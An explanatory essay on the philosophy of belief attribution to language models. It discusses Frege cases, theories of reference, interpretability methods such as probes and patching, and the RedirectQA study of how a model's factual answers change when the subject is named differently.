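# Attributing beliefs to language models that give conflicting answers about the same thing

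## What it is to attribute a belief, and what a language model contains

To attribute a belief to someone is to claim that they take some statement about the world to be true. People often do this to each other, mostly based on what others say, and many now do it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This becomes difficult when a model gives conflicting answers about the same thing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a dataset that asks the same question about a subject under several names. When asked for the occupation of David Guetta, Pythia-12B, an open research model from 2023, answered "DJ". When asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor".

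Those two answers are compatible, since a DJ can also act. For a clearer conflict, suppose someone asked the model two yes-or-no questions, which the researchers did not do, and it affirmed that David Guetta is a DJ but denied that Jack Back is one. These replies cannot both be true, because both names refer to the same man. If we say simply that the model believes this man is a DJ, or that it doesn't, we ignore one of its replies. If we say it believes both replies, we attribute contradictory beliefs to it, which may be wrong if it has only failed to connect the two names or never had a view about Jack Back.

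### The parts of an attribution

Philosophers usually treat belief as a propositional attitude, an attitude towards something that can be true or false, which is called the belief's content. The Guetta case requires a finer division into five parts: the believer, the object the belief is about, the way that object is presented, the internal state that carries the belief, and the endorsement of the statement as true.

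The object is the easy part. There is one man, and "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are coreferring names, two names for the same thing. The trouble starts with how a believer thinks of him, and the standard illustration is Lois Lane. In the Superman stories Lois works beside the reporter Clark Kent and admires Superman, unaware that they are the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out the puzzle as a short argument:

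- Superman is identical to Clark Kent.
- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The rule lets us replace a name with another name for the same thing. This is harmless elsewhere; for example, if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so does Constantinople. But here it leads from two truths to a conclusion that seems false and that Lois would reject.

Lois never draws the conclusion because she does not know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man. But this does not explain what is wrong with the argument, because none of the premises is about whether she knows that. The same rule even implies that she does know it. She surely realises that Superman is Superman, so if we can swap one name for the other, she also realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

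The puzzle also arises from what Lois accepts. Disquotation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls it, is the principle that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If the names were interchangeable in reports of her beliefs, she would believe a proposition and its negation, and so be irrational, even though she only lacks a piece of information. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who posed the puzzle in 1892, concluded that belief reports are sensitive to the believer's mode of presentation, the way an object is given to a thinker. Philosophers still dispute the details, but they use the term "Frege case" for a case in which a thinker has conflicting attitudes to one object because it is presented in two ways that the thinker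 has not connected.

The Guetta answers look like a Frege case, and they may be one. But in the story, Lois is well acquainted with each of her two men and has no idea that they are the same. We have no such information about Pythia, only two strings of letters and two outputs, and a string is not yet a mode of presentation. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, makes this distinction by separating the form (the words themselves), the sense and the referent, and asks whether that three-way split belongs only to our theory of language or also describes what happens inside a model.

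That question concerns the vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries a content. Lois's vehicle is something in her brain, and Pythia's would be some pattern of numbers. How much the vehicle matters depends on one's theory of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist views, which focus on the internal representations that realise a belief, with dispositionalist views, which define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. A representationalist wants to know whether "DJ" and "actor" come from one vehicle or two, while a dispositionalist can ignore the model's internals and ask what it would say and do across a wider range of cases.

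Finding a vehicle with the right content would still not show that a system has a belief, because a system can represent a proposition without taking it to be true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful. A system that represents it might believe it, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes lead to very different behaviour.

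Spoken words show the same gap. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, describe a pupil, Robin, who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd as an assertion, because to assert something is to vouch for believing it. It makes sense if Robin is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. The 12 models they tested mostly respected this difference. When Robin was reading aloud, the share of "yes, that makes sense" verdicts was higher by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first, and by 40 if they did not. But these verdicts are about an imagined speaker, so they don't settle whether a model is asserting what it says. Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia 15 worked examples in the form "Q: … A:", then the new question, and took the first line of its continuation as the answer. Filling in the next line of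 a quiz could be like asserting something, or it could be more like Robin reading from the worksheet. The conditions in Disquotation (sincere, reflective, competent) are hard to check here.

Some philosophers hold that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives a defeasible basis for attributing beliefs to models, so long as "belief" is understood in undemanding terms, but that attributing consciousness calls for greater caution. Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind; in this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature. A more pressing objection here is that a model's outputs change so much from prompt to prompt that it is doubtful whether the model has stable belief-like states. Conflicting answers about one man are an example of this instability.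 Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute the objection to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein.

### What the network holds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, until its predictions are good. This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The Pythia models are base models. To make a chatbot, developers train a base model further on conversations and human preferences.

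Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that Paperno puts at typically about 4,000 entries. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling:

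h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The attention step moves information between token positions, so the vector at "Back" can include information from the earlier "Jack". h′(ℓ) is the layer's input plus the attention step's contribution. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Because every layer adds to a running total, a researcher can inspect or change the vectors at any depth.

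A model's activations are the vectors it computes for a particular text. When someone asks about Guetta and then about Back, the weights stay the same, but the activations differ from the first layer on because the two names consist of different tokens. If the model treats both names as names of one man, its layers must produce this result, for instance by adding to the vectors at "Jack Back" some of what they add at "David Guetta".

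A dispositional belief is one that a person holds even when it is inactive, as people believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. An occurrent belief is a judgment that someone is making right now. Chalmers places dispositional beliefs in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. So "Pythia believes that Guetta is a DJ" could be a claim about what training has left in the weights, or about what happens while the model processes one question. The weights might hold a fact that never shows up in the activations when the question uses the wrong name.

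To find out what activations contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. The usual form is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is an activation vector, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For example, one could collect the vectors at the end of many people's names, label each person as a musician or not, fit the probe, and test it on new names. If the probe classified Jack Back as a musician while the model still answered "actor", it would be natural to conclude that the model knew he was a musician.

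That conclusion would be too quick, and Barez and colleagues list several reasons. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property; a musician probe might be detecting names that sound like stage names. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. And a complicated enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. One partial check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones, but this tests only what the activations contain, not whether later layers use it.

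Evidence of use comes from interventions, deliberate changes to activations or weights that someone makes to see how the output changes. One method takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes it from the vector:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing a direction from a model's activations makes its behaviour worse, the model was relying on something along that direction. Millière and Buckner cite a case in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. But Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who introduced this removal test in 2021, found that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information it reads, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes.

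Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activations from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects flipped the model's prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

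Interventions also have limits. Removing one piece of information from a model may damage others. Unchanged behaviour does not prove that the removed information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or have another way to reach the answer.

### Four diagnoses

Nishida and colleagues measured the model's answers but did not look inside it, so their example leaves four explanations open. One way to tell them apart is to ask what should happen under each if someone told the model that David Guetta and Jack Back are the same man.

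The model may have two unconnected representations, one that it uses for "David Guetta" and another for "Jack Back". If so, it is in Lois's situation, and the example is a true Frege case. When Lois learns that Clark is Superman, she can no longer believe both that Superman flies and that Clark does not. A model in her position that learns Guetta is Back should likewise have to resolve a conflict, most likely in favour of "DJ". It should also become able to say about Guetta whatever it could previously say only about Back, and vice versa.

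Or the model may have a single representation of the man, including his occupation, that a question using "Jack Back" fails to retrieve, much as people fail to recall a name on the tip of their tongue. The model would then have no conflicting view to abandon, and telling it that Jack Back is the same man would work as a reminder, after which it should answer "DJ". Reminders that never state the identity, such as the title of a track he released as Jack Back, should also work.

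"Actor" may also be a guess with no belief behind it. In another of Nishida and colleagues' examples, Pythia-12B correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as "baseball player", but answered "actor" for the common misspelling "Stan Covaleski". It seems unlikely that the model has a belief about some actor called Covaleski. More plausibly, it answers "actor" when it cannot place a name, though two examples chosen as illustrations are weak evidence for this. If "actor" is a guess, the model should readily switch to "DJ" once told that Back is a DJ. Before that, its answer should vary with the wording of the question, and it should often give "actor" for invented names too. The hypothetical denial that Back is a DJ would also be a guess.

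The last possibility is that the model is one believer whose beliefs are divided by context, which philosophers call fragmentation. Both answers then express beliefs, each active in different circumstances. The division need not follow the two names. The model might agree in conversation that Back is Guetta and that Guetta is a DJ, and still write "actor" when asked in a quiz format. Telling the model that Back is Guetta should therefore correct its answer in some settings but not in others.

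Three of the four diagnoses predict the same immediate result, a change to "DJ", so that result can't distinguish between them. Telling a model something in a prompt also changes only its activations, not its weights. With "Jack Back is David Guetta" in the prompt, a model can work out the answer by substitution, whatever it held before. In a fresh conversation "actor" will probably return, which would not be a sign of fragmentation, since the weights never took in the correction. Training the model on the identity would be a more demanding way of telling it. With either method, the informative results are whether other facts transfer, whether unrelated reminders work, and how steady "actor" was to begin with.

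Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names refer to the same thing, mixing in false pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on true and false pairs, was 0.522, where chance is 0.5, and it affirmed only about a third of the true pairs. This is weak evidence that the model's representations of the two names are unconnected, because it was also close to chance on pairs that differ only in spelling, where the factual answers of the models in the study were most consistent. Pythia-12B can evidently fail to say that two names refer to the same thing and still use the same fact in answering questions about either.

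## When two answers about one thing conflict

Whether two answers conflict depends partly on the question. A man can have several occupations, so "DJ" and "actor" are different answers that can both be true. But he can have only one birthplace, so "Paris" and "Lyon" are incompatible answers. They can't both be true, though both may be false. If one answer affirms a statement and the other denies it, the answers are contradictory, and exactly one of them is true.

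If someone gives two birthplaces for one man, their beliefs conflict only given the further fact that nobody is born in two places. They may never have considered that fact and both beliefs together, so their mistake differs from accepting both a statement and its denial. Other answers only look incompatible. For example, "Cape Town" and "South Africa" are both true answers about where the novelist J. M. Coetzee was born.

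All of this assumes that the two answers are about the same thing. If "Jack Back", an alias of David Guetta, refers to nobody in a model's output, then "Jack Back is an actor" is not a false statement about Guetta and can't conflict with anything the model says about him. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, show why this matters in practice with the example of a model writing a biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano that contains mistakes. If "Peano" in that text referred to no one, we could not call its mistaken claims false.

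### Whether a model's names refer to anything

The usual reason for doubt is that a language model learns from text alone. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their talk of coconuts perfectly. They argue that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it has never come across one. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position with every word.

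*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Now suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read this claim in a very short article, so the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. It still seems plain that he is talking about Peano and that his message is false. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's information, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

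Externalist philosophers explain this by the word's history. In Saul Kripke's version, people first attach a name to someone, for instance at a baptism, and then pass it from speaker to speaker. Anyone who receives the name through this chain can use it to refer to that person, however little they know about him. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read would be at the end of the same chain. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the idea that a model has only bare strings to work with. People have already used the strings in its training text to refer to things, and this history can determine what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it.

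They do not claim to have settled the matter. A model would have to belong to a linguistic community in roughly the way Luke does, which may require intending to use words as the community does. They think a very light, implicit intention would be enough, like those we readily attribute to small children, but they leave open whether models can have one.

Kripke said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it as the giver did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain of speakers who use it for the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that this intention matters only because it secures continuity when a speaker first picks up a name. After that, on Koch's account, people use the name more or less automatically, and they keep referring to the same person as long as they don't decide to use it differently.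 Koch assumes that models have no intentions, and holds that their design secures the continuity instead, because developers build them to apply words exactly as they are used in the training text.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), objects to the phrase "just the same way". Models build vectors from statistics about text, which does not appear to be how people learn words. They also can't see a beach ball and call it red, as some of the people who wrote their training text could. Green agrees with Koch that the names refer, but argues for this using J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka" with a sense of which word is the noun and which the verb can produce Swahili words meaning that the dog barks, even without knowing what they mean. Since models are sensitive to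 grammar, Green concludes that they too produce real words, with the usual meanings and referents.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2026), replies that the original claim was about what developers build models to do with names, and that very different machinery can do the same thing. People also don't need to see a thing to refer to it by name, which is one of the main points of the causal theory. Koch then argues against the alternative. If an English speaker coughs and makes a sound like "go", they haven't uttered the word "go", because they didn't intend to. So phatic acts seem to need intentions. And if Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, Koch has not referred to that person, even though Koch's grammar is faultless.

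This last example seems to refute the idea that grammar is enough. Something has to connect a particular use of a name with its bearer, and the causal theory at least offers a candidate. But Koch's account of the continuity is rather loose. A model trained to predict text will continue people's uses of a name, and people often use one name for several bearers. Green discusses "Aristotle", which can mean the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green says the name is ambiguous in a model's output, as it is in ours, and that the surrounding sentence usually settles which man it means, though sometimes nothing does.

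A model may not even need to belong to a community for its names to refer. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that a model's words can refer in this derivative way, through causal links to words that people wrote. They see a problem for this view when a model invents a name for a new thing, because there is no original to copy. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that models can use names within an existing practice but can't act as the producers of such a practice. Neither limit affects "Jack Back", because people were already using that name for Guetta.

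Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this line of thought. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right intentions, and that language models don't have them. Their main evidence that meaning depends on intentions comes from ambiguity. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she sees an animal, when everyone around her can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners would take her to mean the other kind. The intention need not be conscious. It can consist in her concept of the animal having led her to use the word.

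Their case against models having such intentions is mixed. They argue that a model has one vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about, and one for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. This is true only of the model's initial vectors. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, as Grindrod notes, so "bat" can have different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket.

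They have a better argument, which involves an imagined community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But externalists can accept this. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, people on Twin Earth use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both hold matching beliefs, but the word refers to a different liquid on each. Two models with identical weights could likewise produce words with different referents. So the dispute is again about whether a word's reference requires an intention in whoever or whatever produces it.

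If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply all the meaning in a model's answers, so two answers conflict only as readers interpret them. Researchers could still count how often the answers are true when read in the ordinary way. But they could not infer beliefs from what the model asserts, because it would not be asserting anything.

If models do inherit reference, "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" in a model's output can refer to the same man even if nothing inside the model connects the names, because a chain of use leads from each name back to him. In the same way, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to one man whether or not Lois Lane connects them. So if a model gives Guetta and Back different birthplaces, both answers are about the same man and at least one is false. This doesn't show how many representations of him the model has, if any, because the shared reference comes from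 outside the model.

In Gareth Evans's rival version of the causal theory, the information that speakers associate with a name matters more. Koch explains that, for Evans, a name refers to the main causal source of that information. Suppose that everything Pythia-12B associates with "Jack Back" comes from texts about other people called Jack. Then, on Evans's view, it is doubtful that the name refers to Guetta when the model uses it. On Kripke's view it still could, since Koch allows that a chatbot may take over a name and its reference from the person who typed it into the prompt. So if "actor" is only a guess, it may also be unclear whether it is a guess about Guetta.

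### How often a change of name changes the answer

The Guetta example comes from RedirectQA, a dataset that Nishida and colleagues built from Wikipedia's redirects. Someone who looks up "NYT" on Wikipedia lands on the article "The New York Times", and editors often label such a redirect by type, in this case as an initialism. The researchers picked 33 labels that mark real differences in naming. They left out redirects from a book's title to its author, for example, because the two are different things.

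They then took facts of 16 kinds, including occupation, sport and city of birth, from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For each fact they wrote questions that differ only in the name of the subject. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names. Each pair consists of the title of the Wikipedia article, which they call the canonical name, and another name that redirects to it. The other names fall into three types, with some names belonging to more than one:

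| Type of name | Number | Example | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Generally in between |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |

The researchers tested 13 models, none newer than 2025. Ten were research models with public training text: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2. The others were Qwen 3 30B-A3B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For all 13, changing the name sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Larger models within a family were often more consistent than smaller ones.

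Initialisms were especially difficult among the alternative names. Long names caused less trouble, possibly because they often contain parts of the usual name. The difference does not seem to depend on whether a model can confirm that the names refer to the same thing. When asked directly, Pythia-12B accepted 49.5% of true pairs involving initialisms and 46.1% of those involving long names.

Sometimes a model answers correctly only when given the less standard name. Pythia-12B gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, which is wrong, but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, the same man. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the name Wikipedia prefers is not necessarily the one that lets a model retrieve a fact most reliably. That is plausible, but this example is weak support for it because "soccer" would be a sensible guess about any athlete with a Spanish nickname.

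The researchers call a pair of answers consistent if both are right or both are wrong. If a model said that J. M. Coetzee was born in London and that J M Coetzee was born in Sydney, the pair would count as consistent because both answers are false, even though they are incompatible. The Guetta pair counts as inconsistent, although "DJ" and "actor" are compatible. Software marks the answers by looking for strings from a list, so a true answer that is missing from the list counts as wrong. RedirectQA therefore measures how much a model's access to the expected answer depends on the name, rather than how often the model contradicts itself.

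An earlier pilot gives an idea of how much these choices matter. Before building RedirectQA, the researchers added redirect names to PopQA, an existing set of questions, and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs. One answer was right and the other wrong in 23.7% of them. This figure is easy to mistake for a result on RedirectQA, but it comes from different data and from a single model. The pairs divided as follows:

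| | Right under the other name | Wrong under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the canonical name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the canonical name | 608 | 6,775 |

In about 61% of the "consistent" pairs, the model was therefore wrong both times, and some of these pairs may contain incompatible answers. The 23.7% figure also understates the effect of the name. Switching from the canonical name to the other name turned 40% of Pythia-12B's correct answers into incorrect ones, but only 8% of its incorrect answers into correct ones.

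The two answers are still far from independent. The model was right 49% of the time under canonical names and 34% of the time under the others. If the answers were independent, about half of all pairs would have had one right and one wrong answer, more than twice the actual share. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because an easy question is easy under any name. But some could also come from what a model learns under one name partly carrying over to another.

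Nishida and colleagues tested this by searching training text with software that matches phrases to Wikipedia entries. They searched the Pile, the collection of about 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia and OpenSciRef models trained, and a tenth of OLMo 2's training text. For each question, they counted how often the subject appears under the name in the question and how often it appears under any name. If a model stores facts separately for each name, only mentions under the name in the question should help it answer. If the names are connected in some way, mentions of "David Guetta" should also help it answer questions about "Jack Back".

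Because the two counts tend to rise together, the researchers used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related once the influence of a third has been removed. Let E be the logarithm of the count under any name, S the logarithm of the count under the name in the question, and A the model's accuracy. Then the partial correlation of E with A, allowing for S, is:

ρ(E, A | S) = [ρ(E, A) − ρ(E, S) ρ(S, A)] / √[(1 − ρ(E, S)²)(1 − ρ(S, A)²)]

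For Pythia-12B and non-canonical names, the value for the count under any name (E), allowing for the count for the particular name (S), was 0.146. The value for S, allowing for E, was 0.064. In all ten research models, E still predicted accuracy after allowing for S, for both canonical and other names, with values between 0.065 and 0.197. For canonical names, S added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the names of one thing are partly coupled, meaning that a fact is available under more than one name but not equally under all of them.

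The evidence fits this conclusion but is modest. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation. The analysis also pools all types of name. "Sarközy" and "Sarkozy" may well be coupled because they share most of their letters, which would tell us little about names as different as "Jack Back" and "David Guetta". The matching software may also miss mentions, making the count for a particular name inaccurate, and the total count may be compensating for that error. The effect of the total count remained when the analysis included only non-canonical names with more than ten mentions, which suggests that very rare names were not responsible.

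### Ruling out other explanations

A model may change its answer when the name for a thing changes, for reasons that have little to do with how it represents that thing. The most obvious reason is that the name is ambiguous. RedirectQA's alternative names include 977 labelled as surnames and 395 labelled as given names. Nishida and colleagues removed names that exactly match the Wikidata label of another thing, but a surname can still belong to many people whose labels give their full names. A model that receives only the surname may answer truthfully about one of the others, in which case its answers are about two different people and don't conflict.

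Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, studied this problem with 49 names that can stand for a company or for something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They first made sure that each model could describe both meanings of a name when the prompt specified which one. Then they asked for something that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked which meaning the model used. They did not check whether the answer was correct.

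On average, the models used the right reading 80% of the time when the prompt gave only the name, and 90.5% of the time when it also gave the type of thing, as in "company Apple". Most of the remaining errors involved the reading a model didn't favour. Models were right an average of 85% of the time on that reading and 99% on the favoured one. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", for example, the model Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation. Models tended to favour the reading that was more popular on Wikipedia, where the company Boeing is more popular than its founder.

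A hint about the type of thing removes about half of these errors, so a test of two names should include such a hint. The hint must not reveal the answer. For example, calling Jack Back a musician would reveal the answer to a question about his occupation, but not to one about his birthplace. A more direct check is to ask the model to identify the person before it answers.

Sedova and colleagues also asked each model to confirm its own answers, and no model confirmed all of them. Llama-3 did best, confirming all its answers for more than 80% of the names. When the researchers asked for explanations, many of the replies were strange. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and in the next sentence said that he was. It may have committed to "No" before it produced the date. Whatever the cause, a difference in names cannot explain the contradiction, because both answers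 were about one man under one name. A test therefore needs to measure how often a model contradicts itself when the name stays the same.

Random sampling is one source of such disagreement. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

It then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Developers or users set the temperature, T. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that at any temperature above zero, a model may give inconsistent answers to exactly the same question on different occasions.

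It is possible to work out how much disagreement sampling would produce by itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p under one name and q under the other. If we sample one answer under each name, the chance that exactly one of them is right is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average chance of a split between two answers given under the same name. Only (p − q)² is due to the change of name. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the answers will split 42% of the time, but 33 of those 42 percentage points would be there without the change of name. A researcher who asked once under each name and reported every split as an effect of the name would overstate that effect more than fourfold.

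Setting the temperature to zero, as Nishida and colleagues did for GPT-4o-mini, makes the software always choose the most probable token. This removes the randomness but can exaggerate small differences. If "DJ" has a probability of 0.41 and "actor" 0.40 under one name, and these are reversed under the other, the two answers will differ every time, although the probabilities have barely changed. Recording the probabilities avoids this problem.

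Paraphrasing a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's factual answer, as Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021. Nishida and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with questions that GPT-4o had rephrased. The models' accuracy could shift, but the differences between models and between types of name stayed much the same, so the overall pattern does not depend on one wording. This doesn't show that the same pairs of names got conflicting answers both times. For a claim about one pair, such as Guetta and Back, one would want to ask about each name in several wordings. The paraphrases should also keep the direction of the question, because a model may fail for separate reasons when asked which DJ records as Jack Back instead of who Jack Back is.

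The text before a question may also change a model's answer. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as that text gets longer. RedirectQA's scoring mixes consistency with the ability to find the right answer. To separate the two, they wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct and checked whether the model kept its original choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors.

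Asking in another language changes both the name and the rest of the wording. The best-known human example is Kripke's Pierre, who accepts in French that London is pretty but denies it in English. To test which change matters in a model, a researcher could put the French name into an English question and the English name into a French one. RedirectQA can't separate the two effects because it covers only English. The models it tested are also too old to show how much names affect the frontier models of 2026.

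Guessing is the hardest alternative to belief to rule out. Asking a model about invented names, such as Koch's "Buguhajorishka", can show how often it answers "actor" by default, and therefore whether giving that answer for Jack Back is any evidence that it believes he is an actor. Correct answers need the same check, since "soccer" may also be a default.

RedirectQA gives a reason to suspect that many of the wrong answers to its questions are guesses. For their frequency analysis, Nishida and colleagues kept a question only if the matching software had found its subject in the training text under the name used in the question. With the Pile, this left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name, or 14%. The software probably missed some mentions. But if the training text rarely or never used a name for a particular person, the model had little chance to build up separate information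 under that name, and so is unlikely to have two developed views of one person, as Lois Lane does.

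## How a believer can hold conflicting beliefs about one object

Lois Lane has two detailed and conflicting views of one man, yet she makes no mistake in logic. This is hard to explain, because several plausible principles about names, belief and rationality cannot all be true of her. In a 2003 paper whose abstract appears on the reference site The Logic Museum, Jesper Kallestrup sets three of them against each other:

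- Referentialism: the meaning of a name is nothing more than the thing it refers to.
- Disquotation: if someone assents to a sentence, they believe what it expresses.
- Consistency: someone who believes both a statement and its negation is not fully rational.

Together they imply that Lois is not fully rational, since she assents both to "Superman is strong" and to "Clark Kent is not strong". Anyone who thinks she is rational has to reject or weaken at least one of them.

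A fourth principle, Converse Disquotation, holds that if someone understands a sentence and refuses to accept it, they don't believe what it expresses. Lois refuses to accept "Clark Kent is strong", which according to Referentialism expresses the same thing as "Superman is strong". We would then have to say both that she believes it and that she doesn't, so our own description of Lois would be contradictory, whatever we think of her beliefs.

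Someone who doesn't know that two names refer to the same object may hold contradictory beliefs about it. Goodsell (2013), in *Mental Files*, a thesis on how people think about particular objects, describes two other effects. Thales does not know that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. If he wants to see Hesperus and believes that he will see Phosphorus from the garden, we don't expect him to go into the garden. And if he believes that Hesperus is bright and that Phosphorus is large, we don't expect him to infer that something is both bright and large. These two beliefs don't conflict, but he doesn't combine them. One could look for the same failure in a language model without first finding a contradiction in its answers.

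### Frege and Salmon on the content of belief

Frege rejected Referentialism. He held that a name has both a referent and a sense, which is a way of thinking of that referent. The sense of "Aristotle" might be "the pupil of Plato who tutored Alexander". The senses of the words in a sentence combine to form a thought, and thoughts are what people believe. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" therefore express different thoughts, and Lois can accept one and reject the other without contradicting herself. Likewise, if a model affirmed that David Guetta is a DJ and denied that Jack Back is one, it could have two beliefs with different contents.

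To explain how we report such beliefs, Frege said that after "believes that", a name refers to its usual sense instead of its bearer. Donald Davidson found this incredible, and pronouns seem to support him. In "Galileo thought that the Earth moves, and it does", the word "it" refers to a planet and seems to take that reference from "the Earth". Fregeans can answer this without giving up senses. The painter Giorgione got that name from his size, so "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true. The sentence becomes false if we use his other name, Barbarelli, because "so" picks up the name itself. Yet both names refer to the painter in the normal way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the truth of a belief report could similarly depend on a name's sense while the name keeps its ordinary referent.

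Williamson gives a more damaging example in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*. Suppose he tells you, "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955." If "I" contributes the special way in which people think of themselves, this sentence attributes to you a belief about your own birthday, but nobody can hear it that way. A related problem is that many people can share a belief about Bob Smith while each thinks of him differently. Fregeans can reply that a report requires only that the reporter's and believer's ways of thinking be suitably similar, but it is hard to say how similar is enough.

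Williamson also considers a weaker Fregean position, on which senses describe how individuals think but don't explain how belief reports work in ordinary language. This seems to me easier to defend. It keeps Frege's explanation of Lois's state of mind but leaves open how we should report it.

Nathan Salmon keeps Referentialism and gives up Consistency. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, holds that "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express a single proposition, which contains the man himself and no way of thinking of him. Lois takes this proposition under two guises. Belief looks like a relation between a person and a proposition, but Salmon's analysis adds a third term:

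Someone believes a proposition if and only if there is some guise, or way of grasping the proposition, by which they grasp it and under which they are disposed to agree with it.

Here BEL(S, p, g) means that S inwardly agrees to p when taking it in a certain way, the guise g. Salmon says little about what guises are. His main requirement is that a fully rational believer with conflicting attitudes to one proposition takes it under different guises.

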